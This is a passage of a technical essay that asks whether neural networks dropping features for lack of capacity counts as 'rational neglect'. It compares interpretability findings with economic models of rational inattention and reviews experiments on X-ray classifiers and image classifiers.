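An autoencoder may also split one feature over several dictionary entries, or mix several features in one entry, which researchers call hedging. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), both result from minimising the reconstruction error under a limit on how much information the entries can carry, and both can occur in small dictionaries. In this theory, the problem arises when two features are often active together. A rare feature can't often be active with any other feature, so on this account an autoencoder seems more likely to leave it out than to mix it with another.

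Chance can also affect which features an autoencoder finds. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, note that one common type finds different features when training starts from different random weights. They propose a method that adjusts each neuron's bias to control how often the neuron is active. They prove that the method finds all the true features if every hidden state is a combination of a few features with positive weights and certain other conditions hold. In data known to meet these conditions, a feature that the method didn't find would really be absent. They also applied a version of the method to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody has a complete list of such a model's features to check the result against.

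High scores on standard tests don't show that an autoencoder's dictionary is complete. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. So even when an autoencoder scores well, a feature's absence from its dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

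### How to tell the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the training or look for the feature in another way:

| Why the feature is missing | Train longer | Widen the network | Start from new random weights | Test the hidden layer directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Still missing | Appears | Usually missing again if it is much less valuable than the others | Little or no signal |
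| Training stopped early | Appears | May still be missing | Missing again | Weak signal |
| Training reached a poor solution | Often still missing | May appear | May appear | Little or no signal |
| The analysis overlooked it | Probably still overlooked | Probably still overlooked | Probably still overlooked | Clear signal |

Training for longer is often the easiest test, but its results have varied between experiments. In Bal's network with a dimension for every feature, the overlap disappeared with more steps, whereas the small model of Gu and colleagues still hadn't learned the biographies after 16 times as much training. If longer training makes no difference, that is weaker evidence than if it does, because a network can stay on a plateau or in a poor solution for a long time.

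If a feature is missing from a narrow network but appears in a wider one, lack of room isn't necessarily the reason. Wider networks also train differently, and Huang and colleagues found that they forget less of what they learn about rare tasks. A stronger test would start a narrow network from weights that already represent the feature. If ordinary training then removes the feature and lowers the loss, slow learning can't be the reason for its absence. Guo and colleagues' experiments come close to this test, because their networks started with a full-length direction for every feature.

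Making a missing feature more frequent doesn't by itself show why it was missing, because this raises the feature's value in a full network but also speeds up learning and supplies more examples. Researchers therefore need to check what happens to the other features. Their errors should rise if the network was already making the best use of a full layer, since the newly learned feature would take capacity from them. If there was spare room, the network should be able to add the feature without losing accuracy on the rest. The comparison has to account for the other features possibly having fewer examples once one feature is made more frequent.

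Researchers can look for a feature directly by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the hidden values. They need to run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, because a probe can succeed even if training didn't produce the representation. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A linear probe can also miss a feature that the network represents nonlinearly. If a probe does find a direction for the feature, researchers can change the hidden values along it and see whether the output changes as expected. That change would show that the network uses the feature, even if no dictionary lists it.

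## Whether dropping features counts as rational neglect

Even when a network leaves out a feature for lack of room, omitting that particular feature can be a mistake. Calling the omission rational neglect implies that the capacity is more useful elsewhere. Economists make a similar claim about people who ignore information they could easily look up. They have modeled the conditions this claim requires, so we can check how many of them hold for networks.

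### Models of limited attention in economics

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. He measured capacity by the mutual information between the situation and the action, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A person with a capacity of κ bits may learn about anything in any detail, as long as the total stays within κ. The person will inevitably make mistakes but can choose which ones to make less often.

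Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) stress in *Rational Inattention: A Review* that people are limited by their ability to process information, not by their access to it. They also describe a second version of the theory, used in most recent work, that replaces the fixed limit with a penalty λ for each unit of information. The person then maximises the expected payoff minus λ times the information used.

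Suppose a manager has to set a price that should follow some market condition, which varies around its average with variance σ². A mismatch costs the manager r times its square. The best amount of attention is then

attention = max(0, 1 − λ/(2rσ²))

where 1 means that the price follows the condition exactly and 0 means that the manager ignores it. (The price λ is per nat here.) The manager ignores the condition completely when rσ² is at most λ/2. The quantity rσ² is the expected cost of ignoring the condition, and it has the same form as the cost of ignoring a feature in the synthetic networks, which is the feature's importance multiplied by its variance.

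Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, reached a similar rule without information theory. Thousands of variables could matter to a household's spending, from its income to demographic trends in China, but a sensible person thinks about only a few. In the model, the person gives each variable an attention weight m between 0 and 1 and acts as if the variable's deviation from its usual value were m times its actual size. With a weight of 0, the person assumes the usual value, much as a network can output the average of a feature it doesn't represent.

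For independent variables that affect the decision equally, the person chooses each m to minimise

½(1 − m)²σ² + cost of attention

The form of the cost determines whether small considerations disappear. With a cost parameter of 0.5, the best weights are:

| Cost of attention | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee of 0.5 for any attention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 × m | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
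| 0.5 × m² | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the cost of attention is fixed, it equals the benefit for the middle variable, and Gabaix resolves such ties in favour of attention. Only the cost proportional to m both gives small considerations exactly zero attention and lets attention grow gradually above the threshold, so Gabaix recommends it for most uses.

Networks can behave like either of the first two rows. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, common features get a whole dimension or nothing, as under a fixed cost. When features are rare, their shares of a dimension rise gradually from zero, as under a proportional cost.

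### Dividing bits among independent signals

The closest formal match to a network dividing its capacity is a person dividing a fixed number of bits among several independent signals. Suppose there are three normally distributed signals with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

The information gained about a normally distributed signal is half the logarithm of the ratio of its prior variance to its posterior variance (Fulton, 2017, *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*). With base-2 logarithms, b bits reduce a variance of σ² to σ²/4ᵇ, so one bit leaves a quarter of the variance and half a bit leaves half.

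Each small fraction of a bit removes the same proportion of a signal's remaining variance, so it lowers the loss most when given to the signal with the most variance left. The first bit goes entirely to the first signal, whose variance falls from 4 to 1. The first two signals then have equal variance, so they share the second bit equally, and each variance falls to 0.5. The third signal receives nothing until the other two variances have fallen to 0.25, which takes 3 bits in total.

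| Budget (bits) | Bits for each signal | Remaining variances | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.47 |

This procedure is called reverse water-filling. With 2 bits, a little more information about either of the first two signals would lower the error at a rate of 0.69 per bit. The rate for the third signal would be 0.35, so it gets no bits. Scherlis and colleagues derived the same condition for a layer's dimensions, where the marginal value of capacity is equal for all features that receive some and lower for those that receive none.

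If a person faced a penalty of 0.69 per bit instead of a fixed budget of bits, they would use exactly 2 bits and divide them in the same way. The shares of variance removed from the three signals would then be 0.875, 0.5 and 0. These are also the attention weights in Gabaix's model when the penalty is proportional to attention.

The two versions of Sims's theory give different answers once circumstances change. Suppose the variance of the third signal rises from 0.25 to 4:

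| Situation | Bits for signal 1 | Bits for signal 2 | Bits for signal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| After it, with a fixed budget | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After it, with a fixed price | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With a fixed budget, the second signal loses all its bits although nothing about it has changed, whereas with a fixed price per bit, the person acquires more information and the first two signals keep what they had. In a financial model described by Maćkowiak and colleagues, when one market becomes more volatile, investors with a fixed capacity shift their attention to it and neglect a healthy one, whose prices then fall. At a fixed price per bit, the two markets would not affect each other.

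A network of fixed size is like the person with the fixed budget. Its developers are more like someone who faces a fixed price, since they can pay for a larger network when more features become worth representing.

### What carries over to networks

The match is closest for stored facts. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the unknown situation is the whole list of facts about the world, and a trained model can have at most M bits of mutual information with that list. This is Sims's fixed limit applied to memory instead of attention. A fact's frequency plays the role of r, the cost of an error, because it determines how often the model needs the fact. The main difference is that each successive bit about a normally distributed signal is worth less than the one before, whereas every bit of a fact is worth the same in the theory of Gu and colleagues.

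A layer's width is harder to translate into bits because a coordinate that can take any value has no fixed information content. Width limits how many independent quantities the layer can carry, while a bit budget limits how precisely it can carry them. Carrying a continuous signal without error would require infinitely many bits, but a one-dimensional linear layer with perfectly precise values can carry the first of the three signals exactly. Dropping the other two leaves a total error of 1.25, the same as with the 2-bit budget, but the errors on the three signals are 0, 1 and 0.25 instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

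The number of features that can usefully share a dimension also depends on how often they are active. The calculation with bits assumes normal distributions. Sims notes in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* that these are the best form for the remaining uncertainty when the problem is linear-quadratic. But a feature that is zero on 99 per cent of inputs is far from normally distributed. Two such features can share one dimension almost without error if a ReLU reads them, but a ReLU couldn't separate two signals that are always present.

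The economic models do help explain why networks sometimes lose part of the information about several features instead of dropping one. If a manager's best price depends only on the sum of two market conditions, the best signal is about the sum, and the manager may learn nothing about the difference. Fulton shows more generally that an inattentive person divides information among the combinations of variables that matter for the decision, which need not be the variables an economist would list. Similarly, when two features always occurred together, Elhage and colleagues' networks kept their sum and lost their difference. In such cases, the network neglects a combination of the features, so there is no good answer to which of the two it dropped.

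### How rarity affects the cost of attention

Frequency causes a more serious mismatch. Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, points out that when attention is measured by mutual information, a person has no reason to neglect a situation merely because it is rare. Mutual information is an average, so being precise about a rare situation adds to it only in proportion to how often the situation arises. The benefit of that precision shrinks in the same proportion, so the benefit per unit of information stays the same.

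Woodford tested this prediction against an experiment that Shaw and Shaw published in 1977. One of three letters (E, T or V) appeared briefly at one of eight places around a circle, and four people had to say which letter it was. They knew in advance how often letters would appear at each place. When all places were equally likely, three of the four were about equally accurate everywhere. When some places became more likely than others, the same three became more accurate at those places and less accurate at the unlikely ones.

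In Sims's theory, accuracy should have remained equal across places, even if people always notice where the letter appears. If πᵢ is the frequency of place i and eᵢ is the chance of an error there, the best eᵢ minimises

πᵢeᵢ − πᵢθh(eᵢ)

where θ is the price of information and h(eᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the true letter and its place are known. Both terms contain πᵢ, so it has no effect on the best error rate.

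Woodford therefore proposed measuring the capacity a perceptual system uses by the most information that system could carry under any set of frequencies. By this measure, being ready to identify a letter at a rare place uses capacity even when no letter appears there, so the theory predicts more errors at rarer places. For each of the three people, the data were more than 10¹⁵ times as likely under Woodford's theory as under Sims's, while the fourth person's results fitted neither theory.

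The parameters that hold a fact in a language model hold it whether or not anyone asks about it, so a rare fact takes as much room as a common one of the same length. This is why a threshold frequency exists. It is also consistent with the match with Sims's theory, because there the model learns about the whole list of facts in advance, and rarity lowers the benefit of knowing a fact without changing the number of bits it takes.

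Width falls somewhere between Sims's theory and Woodford's measure. When two rare features share a dimension, each does less harm to the other the rarer it is, just as the cost shrinks with frequency in Sims's theory. But Guo and colleagues found that a represented feature also produces false readings on inputs where it is absent, and these stay almost as common as the feature becomes rarer. This second effect is closer to Woodford's measure, and it makes a network drop features because they are rare.

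### Judging the program instead of each decision

The main argument for calling dropped features rational neglect is that the same condition determines the best allocation in all these models. The units and costs differ, but anything that receives no capacity would have lowered the loss by less than the things that receive some. If a trained network meets this condition, omitting a feature that falls below the threshold is justified in the same way as the manager's decision to ignore a market condition.

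A second argument comes from artificial intelligence. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes bounded optimality as a standard of rationality that real machines can meet. Requiring the best possible decision every time is too strict, since a limited machine can't compute it. A program meets the bounded-optimality standard if it does as well as any other program the same machine could run, across the whole range of situations the machine faces.

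For a neural network, the architecture is the machine and the trained weights are the program. Weights that give a wrong answer to a rare question can still be boundedly optimal if every setting that gets the question right has a higher average loss. The model discussed earlier had room for 200 million bits and did best by storing none of the 20 million bits of facts. It could have stored a missing fact only by giving up patterns in web text that lower the loss more, so its weights as a whole are boundedly optimal despite the wrong answers.

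This standard doesn't assess whether the network's size was a good choice. A network can meet it by making the best use of 70 million parameters, even if its users needed 7 billion.

Some networks follow the economic model by design. Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, trained networks to maximise

(1 − β) × expected utility − β × mutual information between input and output

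where β is between 0 and 1. As β approaches 1, information becomes so expensive that the best strategy is to give the same output for every input. As β approaches 0, the best strategy is to give the best output for each input. Leibfried and Braun applied the cost either to the network as a whole or to each neuron separately, which discourages a neuron from departing from its average activity. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the cost prevented the networks from fitting accidental details of the training images, and the results were competitive with those of dropout.

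The researchers set the penalty on information by choosing β; it did not arise from limited capacity. The networks retained less information about their inputs than their size allowed, which improved their performance on new images. The experiments show that the mathematics of rational inattention can serve as a training objective, but they are not evidence that ordinary training, which has no such penalty, produces the same allocation.

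### Selection without a chooser

One objection to the label "rational inattention" is that "inattention" suggests an agent who could have looked and decided not to, whereas a network doesn't choose anything. Training sets the weights, so the allocation of capacity among features is already fixed by the time the network runs.

Economists don't require such a decision either. Maćkowiak and colleagues call rational inattention an "as-if" model because they don't assume that people solve complicated optimisation problems. A person may work out a good strategy once and reuse it, learn it through experience or acquire it through evolution. A recruiter who reads hundreds of applications a day knows which lines to look at without having calculated their value.

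Woodford gives an example that involves no deliberation. A cell in the blowfly's eye responds most steeply over the range of contrasts that occurs most often in the fly's surroundings, so it distinguishes common contrasts more finely than rare ones. The biologist Simon Laughlin measured this in 1981 and explained it as an efficient use of the cell's limited range of responses. His explanation works whether evolution or early development set the range.

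The reply succeeds if "rational" describes the allocation and not the network. It would fail if someone inferred from it that the network knows which features it leaves out, or would give a reason for leaving them out, because the marginal condition implies neither.

### When the stakes change after training

A rationally inattentive person shifts attention when the stakes change. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe evidence that fund managers follow news about the whole economy more closely in recessions, when it matters more for their returns, and concentrate on individual companies in booms. The people in the letter experiment also adjusted when the frequencies changed. A trained network can't reallocate its storage this way once its weights are fixed.

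The three signals show how much this can increase the loss. Suppose the 2-bit budget is already divided into 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and errors on the third signal then become 16 times as important. The old division now has a weighted loss of 0.5 + 0.5 + 16 × 0.25, or 5. The best division would now be 1, 0 and 1, with a loss of 3. The old division is therefore no longer rational, although it was the best one before the change.

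A network can still activate different stored features for different inputs, such as a medical question and a line of computer code. In the layer that Sarkar and Deka examined, on average fewer than 1 per cent of the features in use were active at a time. Gabaix similarly distinguishes between the many variables people hold in long-term memory and the handful they bring to mind for any decision.

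Some changes to a prompt or to how a model works can therefore make up for neglect. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recalled more of the rare facts it had stored when it could reason before answering. But no prompt can make a layer carry a feature whose direction has length zero. A user can supply a missing fact in the prompt, but the model then has it only for that conversation, and what it has stored doesn't change.

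The comparison with attention best fits how a network activates features, while how it allocates storage is more like what a person has learned over the years. The economic theory has similar limits even for people. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. A network is in a similar position when its situation changes suddenly. Its neglect of features can be called rational for the frequencies and loss it was trained on, but any others need a separate argument.

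### Reallocation under continued training

What a network stores can change if training resumes on different data. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied this with synthetic data built from 50 features. Their networks classified inputs after compressing them through a narrow layer, which had nine dimensions in one setting and five in another. The networks learned several tasks in sequence, each with its own set of features. During each new task, the researchers replayed some examples from earlier tasks.

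To study a single feature, the researchers activated only that feature in the network's input and recorded the resulting vector of hidden values. The vector's length measured how strongly the network represented the feature. They also measured how much the vectors of other features overlapped with it.

Overlap dropped briefly when a new task began, then recovered and kept growing as more features had to fit into the same dimensions. Features with short vectors and a lot of overlap lost strength fastest, especially soon after they first appeared in training. Features with long vectors remained fairly stable even when they overlapped heavily with others, so overlap alone didn't determine what the network forgot.

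The researchers also estimated how many directions each task's features effectively occupied. This number fell slightly when a new task arrived and then rose again, so the network first compressed its existing features and later spread them out. Tasks with rarer features occupied more directions, although their features also overlapped more.

The marginal rule predicts that a network with fixed capacity will lose some old features. Once a task appears only in replayed examples, its features are rarer in the training data, and representing them reduces the loss less. But the rule considers only a feature's current value, and in these networks a feature's survival also depended on how firmly training had established it. Two networks with the same current data could therefore keep different features because they had learned them in a different order.

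It is still unclear how far this departs from the best allocation. All the features in the experiment were equally frequent, so it couldn't show whether networks give up the least valuable ones first. Wasilewski and colleagues also measured vector length, not accuracy, and a feature's vector can shorten without the feature becoming unreadable. The equations they fitted to the changes varied between runs, but the main pattern, that overlap harms weak features most, was stable.

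### Solutions that fall short of the best

Training whose outcome depends on its history will sometimes miss the best allocation, as earlier experiments clearly show. When Chen and colleagues' networks stopped at a pentagon, they left out a sixth feature that a hexagon would have included at a lower loss. This omission wasn't rational, even though capacity was scarce because two dimensions were too few to give each feature its own.

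One reply is to relax the standard to asymptotic bounded optimality, a weaker property that Russell and Subramanian define. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems. A comparable test for networks would measure how much larger a trained network has to be to match the best possible network of a given size. Calling the allocation rational would be a mild idealisation if the trained network had to be 10 per cent larger, but misleading if it had to be ten times as large.

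People fall short as well. The fourth person in the letter experiment favoured certain places for no useful reason even when all were equally likely, and economists still use the theory for the other three. An idealised theory can describe a tendency without fitting every case, but its general success doesn't show whether a particular network's omission of a feature was rational. That requires evidence that including the feature would have raised the loss.

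### Whose costs the loss counts

The most important limit on the label "rational neglect" is that the network's allocation is best for reducing the training loss, which may not reflect how much each feature matters. Suppose a network monitors readings from a chemical plant and can represent only one of two warning patterns. A faulty gauge produces the first pattern in one reading out of a thousand. The second pattern comes before an explosion and occurs in one reading out of a million. If the training loss adds 1 for every missed pattern, regardless of the consequences, the network minimizes its loss by representing the faulty gauge pattern and dropping the one that warns of an explosion.

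| | Faulty gauge | Coming explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Loss for each miss | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss from ignoring it | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Real cost of each miss | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Average real cost of ignoring it | 0.001 | 1 |

Representing the gauge reduces the training loss a thousand times as much as representing the explosion, so the best network by that measure drops the explosion. In the real plant, the explosion matters a thousand times as much as the gauge, so this allocation is disastrous even though it is correct for the loss.

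The same problem arises in language models, because the cross-entropy of a token depends only on the probability that the model gave it. The loss is the same for a digit in a medicine's dose as for a digit in a page number if the model gave both the same probability. If the dose is rare in the training text, neglecting it may be the best use of storage by this measure.

Defenders of the label can answer that rationality is always relative to goals. Economists take a person's preferences as given and ask whether the person's attention serves them. Their theory also allows for harmful neglect. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss voters who pay little attention to politics because each has little at stake, which can distort what governments do. They say the theory also explains when people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as a financial crisis or a pandemic. Mistaken beliefs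 about frequencies do extra damage in this theory, because they affect which information people take in as well as how they interpret it.

On this view, the omission is rational only with respect to the training loss, and whether it is acceptable depends on how well the loss reflects what people care about. In the plant, the engineers could give misses of the second pattern a weight of more than 1,000, so that representing it would reduce the loss more than representing the first. But they would need examples of it, and there is a 37 per cent chance that a million readings would contain none. In that case, no weight in the loss could make the network learn the pattern.

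## Tests of whether a trained network learns like a rationally inattentive agent

Engineers can change the weights in a loss to make a network attend to a rare warning. Researchers can use the same change to test whether training makes the best use of a network. If it does, a network trained with one set of loss weights should score at least as well under those weights as a network of the same design trained with another set. Economists developed similar tests for people, called revealed-preference tests, which infer what goals and how much effort could explain a person's choices under different incentives.

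Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied two such tests to a neural network in *Modeling Machine Learning*. Economists studying people have to infer their payoffs as well as their costs of attention, but they already know a network's payoff, because it is the loss function, and they can change it at will.

### An X-ray classifier trained on three losses

The network was CheXNeXt, a 121-layer image classifier that gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The dataset contains 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3 per cent have the label "pneumonia". If the score is a, the loss on one image is

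−β log a if the label is pneumonia, and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it is not

The weight β sets how much errors on pneumonia cases count, without changing how often those cases occur. Caplin and colleagues used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. An earlier version of the classifier had used about 0.99 to make up for the rarity of pneumonia.

Training is partly random, so the researchers trained hundreds of networks with each weight (400 according to a footnote, 480 according to the technical appendix). For each image, they averaged the scores of 96 networks whose test set included it.

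Weighting the loss changes the scores even if the network learns exactly the same things. If the probability of pneumonia is γ, the score with the lowest expected loss is

βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

For an image that gives the network no information beyond the overall rate of 1.27 per cent, the formula gives a score of 3 per cent at a weight of 0.7, 10 per cent at 0.9 and 56 per cent at 0.99. Caplin and colleagues found that the networks' scores followed this formula closely at every weight. They could therefore convert each score back into a probability and compare what the networks had learned, without the weight's direct effect on the scores.

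### Testing for a fixed set of ways to learn

Caplin and colleagues' first hypothesis, capacity-constrained learning, is that a network's design fixes the set of ways it can sort images into groups with different probabilities of pneumonia, and that training picks the one with the lowest loss. The hypothesis generalises Sims's fixed-capacity version of rational inattention and is close to the condition for rational neglect.

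The test relies on the set being the same for every loss. Whatever the networks learned with a weight of 0.7 was also feasible with a weight of 0.99, since the design and the images hadn't changed. Each loss should therefore be lowest for the networks trained on it. These are the measured losses after the conversion of the scores:

| Loss used to judge the networks | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
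|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The hypothesis predicts that the lowest values lie on the diagonal, but training with a weight of 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. Even when loss was measured at a weight of 0.99, training with 0.7 and converting the scores afterwards gave a lower loss than training with 0.99. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis with p = 0.001, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons.

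The differences are small, however. At a weight of 0.99, training with 0.7 instead of 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.00005, or about 0.4 per cent. Comparing this difference with how much the networks learned is more informative. Giving every image the same score, chosen to minimise the loss, would leave a loss of about 0.0154. Training with 0.99 reduced this by 0.00170 and training with 0.7 reduced it by 0.00175, so the improvement was about 3 per cent smaller with 0.99.

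The hypothesis does not hold exactly for this network, but it did fairly well as an approximation. The test can't show how good the approximation is, because it compares each network only with networks trained on the other two losses. A much better solution that none of the three losses produced would not appear in the table.

### Testing for costly learning

The second hypothesis, costly learning, is that training minimises the loss plus a cost that depends on the way of learning. Caplin and colleagues call this a pseudo-cost because it need not correspond to computing time or money. The first hypothesis is the special case in which every feasible way of learning has zero cost and every other way has infinite cost.

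A cost of this kind can explain any single row of the table, since the better alternative may have had too high a cost. But the cost must be the same for every loss function, which makes the hypothesis testable.

Take the networks trained with 0.7 and 0.9, and count losses in units of 0.00001. At a weight of 0.9, the 0.7 way of learning would have lowered the loss by 2.529 units. Training didn't select it, so it must cost at least 2.529 units more than the 0.9 way. At a weight of 0.7, training did select it, although the 0.9 way would have raised the loss by only 2.548 units. The extra cost can therefore be at most 2.548 units. The same reasoning applies to the other neighbouring pair:

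| Ways of learning | Extra cost of the first is at least | Extra cost of the first is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 compared with 0.9 | 2.529 | 2.548 |
| 0.9 compared with 0.99 | 4.463 | 9.938 |

If a lower limit had exceeded the upper limit beside it, no cost could have explained the results. The general test uses cycles, in which networks trained on different losses exchange their ways of learning. The costs cancel out over a cycle, so the changes in loss must add up to zero or more. Three losses give only five cycles, and all five passed.

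The tightest cycle passed by 0.019 units, the difference between 2.529 and 2.548. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the images, the results satisfied the condition exactly in 53 per cent of the samples. One would expect a share near one half if the true margin were zero. The data are therefore compatible with costly learning, but they don't support it strongly.

Caplin and colleagues argue that the test was demanding because matching the three ways of learning to the losses in any other order would have violated the condition. They are right, but swapping the 0.7 and 0.9 ways would violate it by only 0.019 units. The experiment covers one architecture and one disease, so it leaves open whether other networks would pass.

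### What the as-if cost could be

Caplin and colleagues connect the pseudo-cost with implicit regularisation, the idea that training behaves as though the loss contained an extra penalty on complicated solutions. But a shortage of examples, or anything else that makes training with a high weight on pneumonia less effective, would produce the same table.

Each network trained on about 78,000 images, of which roughly 1,000 showed pneumonia. A high weight concentrates the loss on those 1,000 images. One way to express the effect is to calculate how many equally weighted images would give an average with the same sampling noise:

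| Weight on pneumonia | Share of the total weight on pneumonia images | Equivalent number of equally weighted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 76,800 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47,200 |
| 0.99 | 56% | 3,150 |

At a weight of 0.99, accidental details of about 1,000 images, and any mistakes in their labels, strongly influence what the network learns. The measured losses fit this explanation, since they rose about four times as much between 0.9 and 0.99 as between 0.7 and 0.9. The numbers in the table are only a rough guide, because images also differ in how much they affect training.

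Another explanation, from *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), is that weights give a classifier the right incentive for choosing how to classify cases but can weaken its incentive to learn about them. In two applications, training without weights and transforming the predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss than the standard practice of training with weights. Three of the four researchers had also run the X-ray experiment, so this is an extension of their work and not an independent replication.

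*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) provides a formula for this incentive. Suppose a group of patients has a 10 per cent risk of pneumonia, and a network could divide them into equal groups with risks of 8 and 12 per cent. Making this distinction lowers the group's average loss by about 0.0014 when the loss weight is 0.7, but by only 0.0002 when it is 0.99. Gans points out that the usual controls on complexity, such as weight decay and early stopping, don't scale with the loss weights. A distinction may therefore be worth making under one loss but not another, and if the network doesn't make it, no later adjustment of the scores can recover it.

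The size of this effect depends on the scale of the loss, as Gans also notes. In the X-ray experiment, the average weight per image fell from 0.31 to 0.02 as β rose from 0.7 to 0.99. Rescaling both losses to an average weight of 1 reverses the order, so that the distinction is worth 0.0045 at β = 0.7 and 0.0092 at β = 0.99. Caplin and colleagues trained with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the scale of the loss. The shortage of pneumonia images therefore seems the more likely reason for their result, although the experiment did not compare the two explanations. Adding pneumonia images would be one way to compare them, since the gap between the weights should then shrink.

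The losses in the table also come from test images, whereas training minimises the loss on training images. A network could have the lowest possible training loss and still fail the first test, so the rejection doesn't show that training got stuck in a poor solution.

The result doesn't show that the network had spare capacity either. Caplin and colleagues never varied the size of the network, and a network with unlimited capacity could pass or fail depending on how well its training went. They also tested only predictions. A network that predicts slightly worse than another may lack a feature, or it may represent the same features and combine them less accurately.

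### How people do on the first test

People often fail the first test too, but for a different reason. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from earlier experiments. In one, 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. Their accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward for a correct answer to 75 per cent at the highest. With a fixed capacity and a single task, a higher reward should have made no difference. When people judged angles, higher rewards didn't clearly improve their accuracy, so a fixed capacity may describe some tasks well.

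The people evidently had spare attention and used more of it when the reward was higher. A network could do something similar if the loss affected how long it trained, and Caplin, Martin and Marx suggest checking this. In their experiment, though, raising the weight on pneumonia made the networks worse by every measure, including the one that gave pneumonia the most weight.

### When researchers infer the objective as well

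Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier study, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*. They tested 200 image classifiers, spanning five architectures, that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and cats. Each test compared 20 networks of one architecture that differed only in how long they had trained, from 10 passes through the data to 200. All the groups passed, and the researchers interpret this as showing that the networks behave like rationally inattentive agents.

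This is weaker evidence than the X-ray experiment because the researchers looked for any utilities that would make the networks' decisions optimal given a common cost of information, instead of using the networks' actual objective. Each network has its own utility, a table of 100 numbers giving the value of every combination of true and predicted class. With one cost per network, 20 networks have 2,020 adjustable numbers. The data contain 1,800 independent numbers, the rates at which each network assigned images of each class to the ten possible answers.

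A test with so much freedom is hard to fail. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that a utility of zero for every outcome passes trivially, so they also measured how far the data could change before the test failed, and they report large margins. The networks also passed a stricter version in which all 20 had the same utility, but the average margin was about a twentieth as large.

The test also compares networks trained for different lengths of time. A network that stops after 10 passes through the training data makes more mistakes because it hasn't finished learning, but the test attributes the difference to the network's utility function.

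The inferred utilities also look unstable. For the VGG16 architecture, the simplest utility that fitted the data assigned a value of 170.69 to correct answers about trucks and 1.43 to those about ships. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude that this network gives trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. With a different schedule for reducing the training step size, the same architecture had values of 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships. The two classes are equally common in the dataset, so neither set of values is likely to describe what training rewarded.

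The fitted model is still useful for predicting how noise in the training images affects accuracy. It predicted each class's accuracy at new noise levels to within 5.9 percentage points. But a model can interpolate between observed results this well even if the networks didn't make the best use of their capacity.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) extends the approach to systems built around language models, again inferring the utility from decisions. Other economists test whether language models' choices are consistent with any stable preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. All these studies examine the decisions of already trained models, so they give little information about how training divided the models' capacity.

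### An experiment that measures the features

A direct test of rational neglect would vary frequency and importance separately, then examine the features inside the network. The synthetic networks of Elhage and colleagues suit this test because the experimenter sets both quantities and can read each feature's direction from the weights.

The features could have frequencies of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, each combined with importances of 1, 10 and 100. Three of the nine combinations have the same product of frequency and importance, so ignoring any of them costs nearly the same:

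| Frequency | Importance | Loss from ignoring the feature | Times active in 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.031 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.033 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.033 | 100 |

If a shortage of examples harms heavily weighted rare features, the network should represent the last of the three features worst, and the gap should shrink when the training set grows tenfold at the same frequencies. If the gap remains, the cause may be interference, because high importance also multiplies the errors from false readings. In that case, even the best network might give the three features different amounts of capacity.

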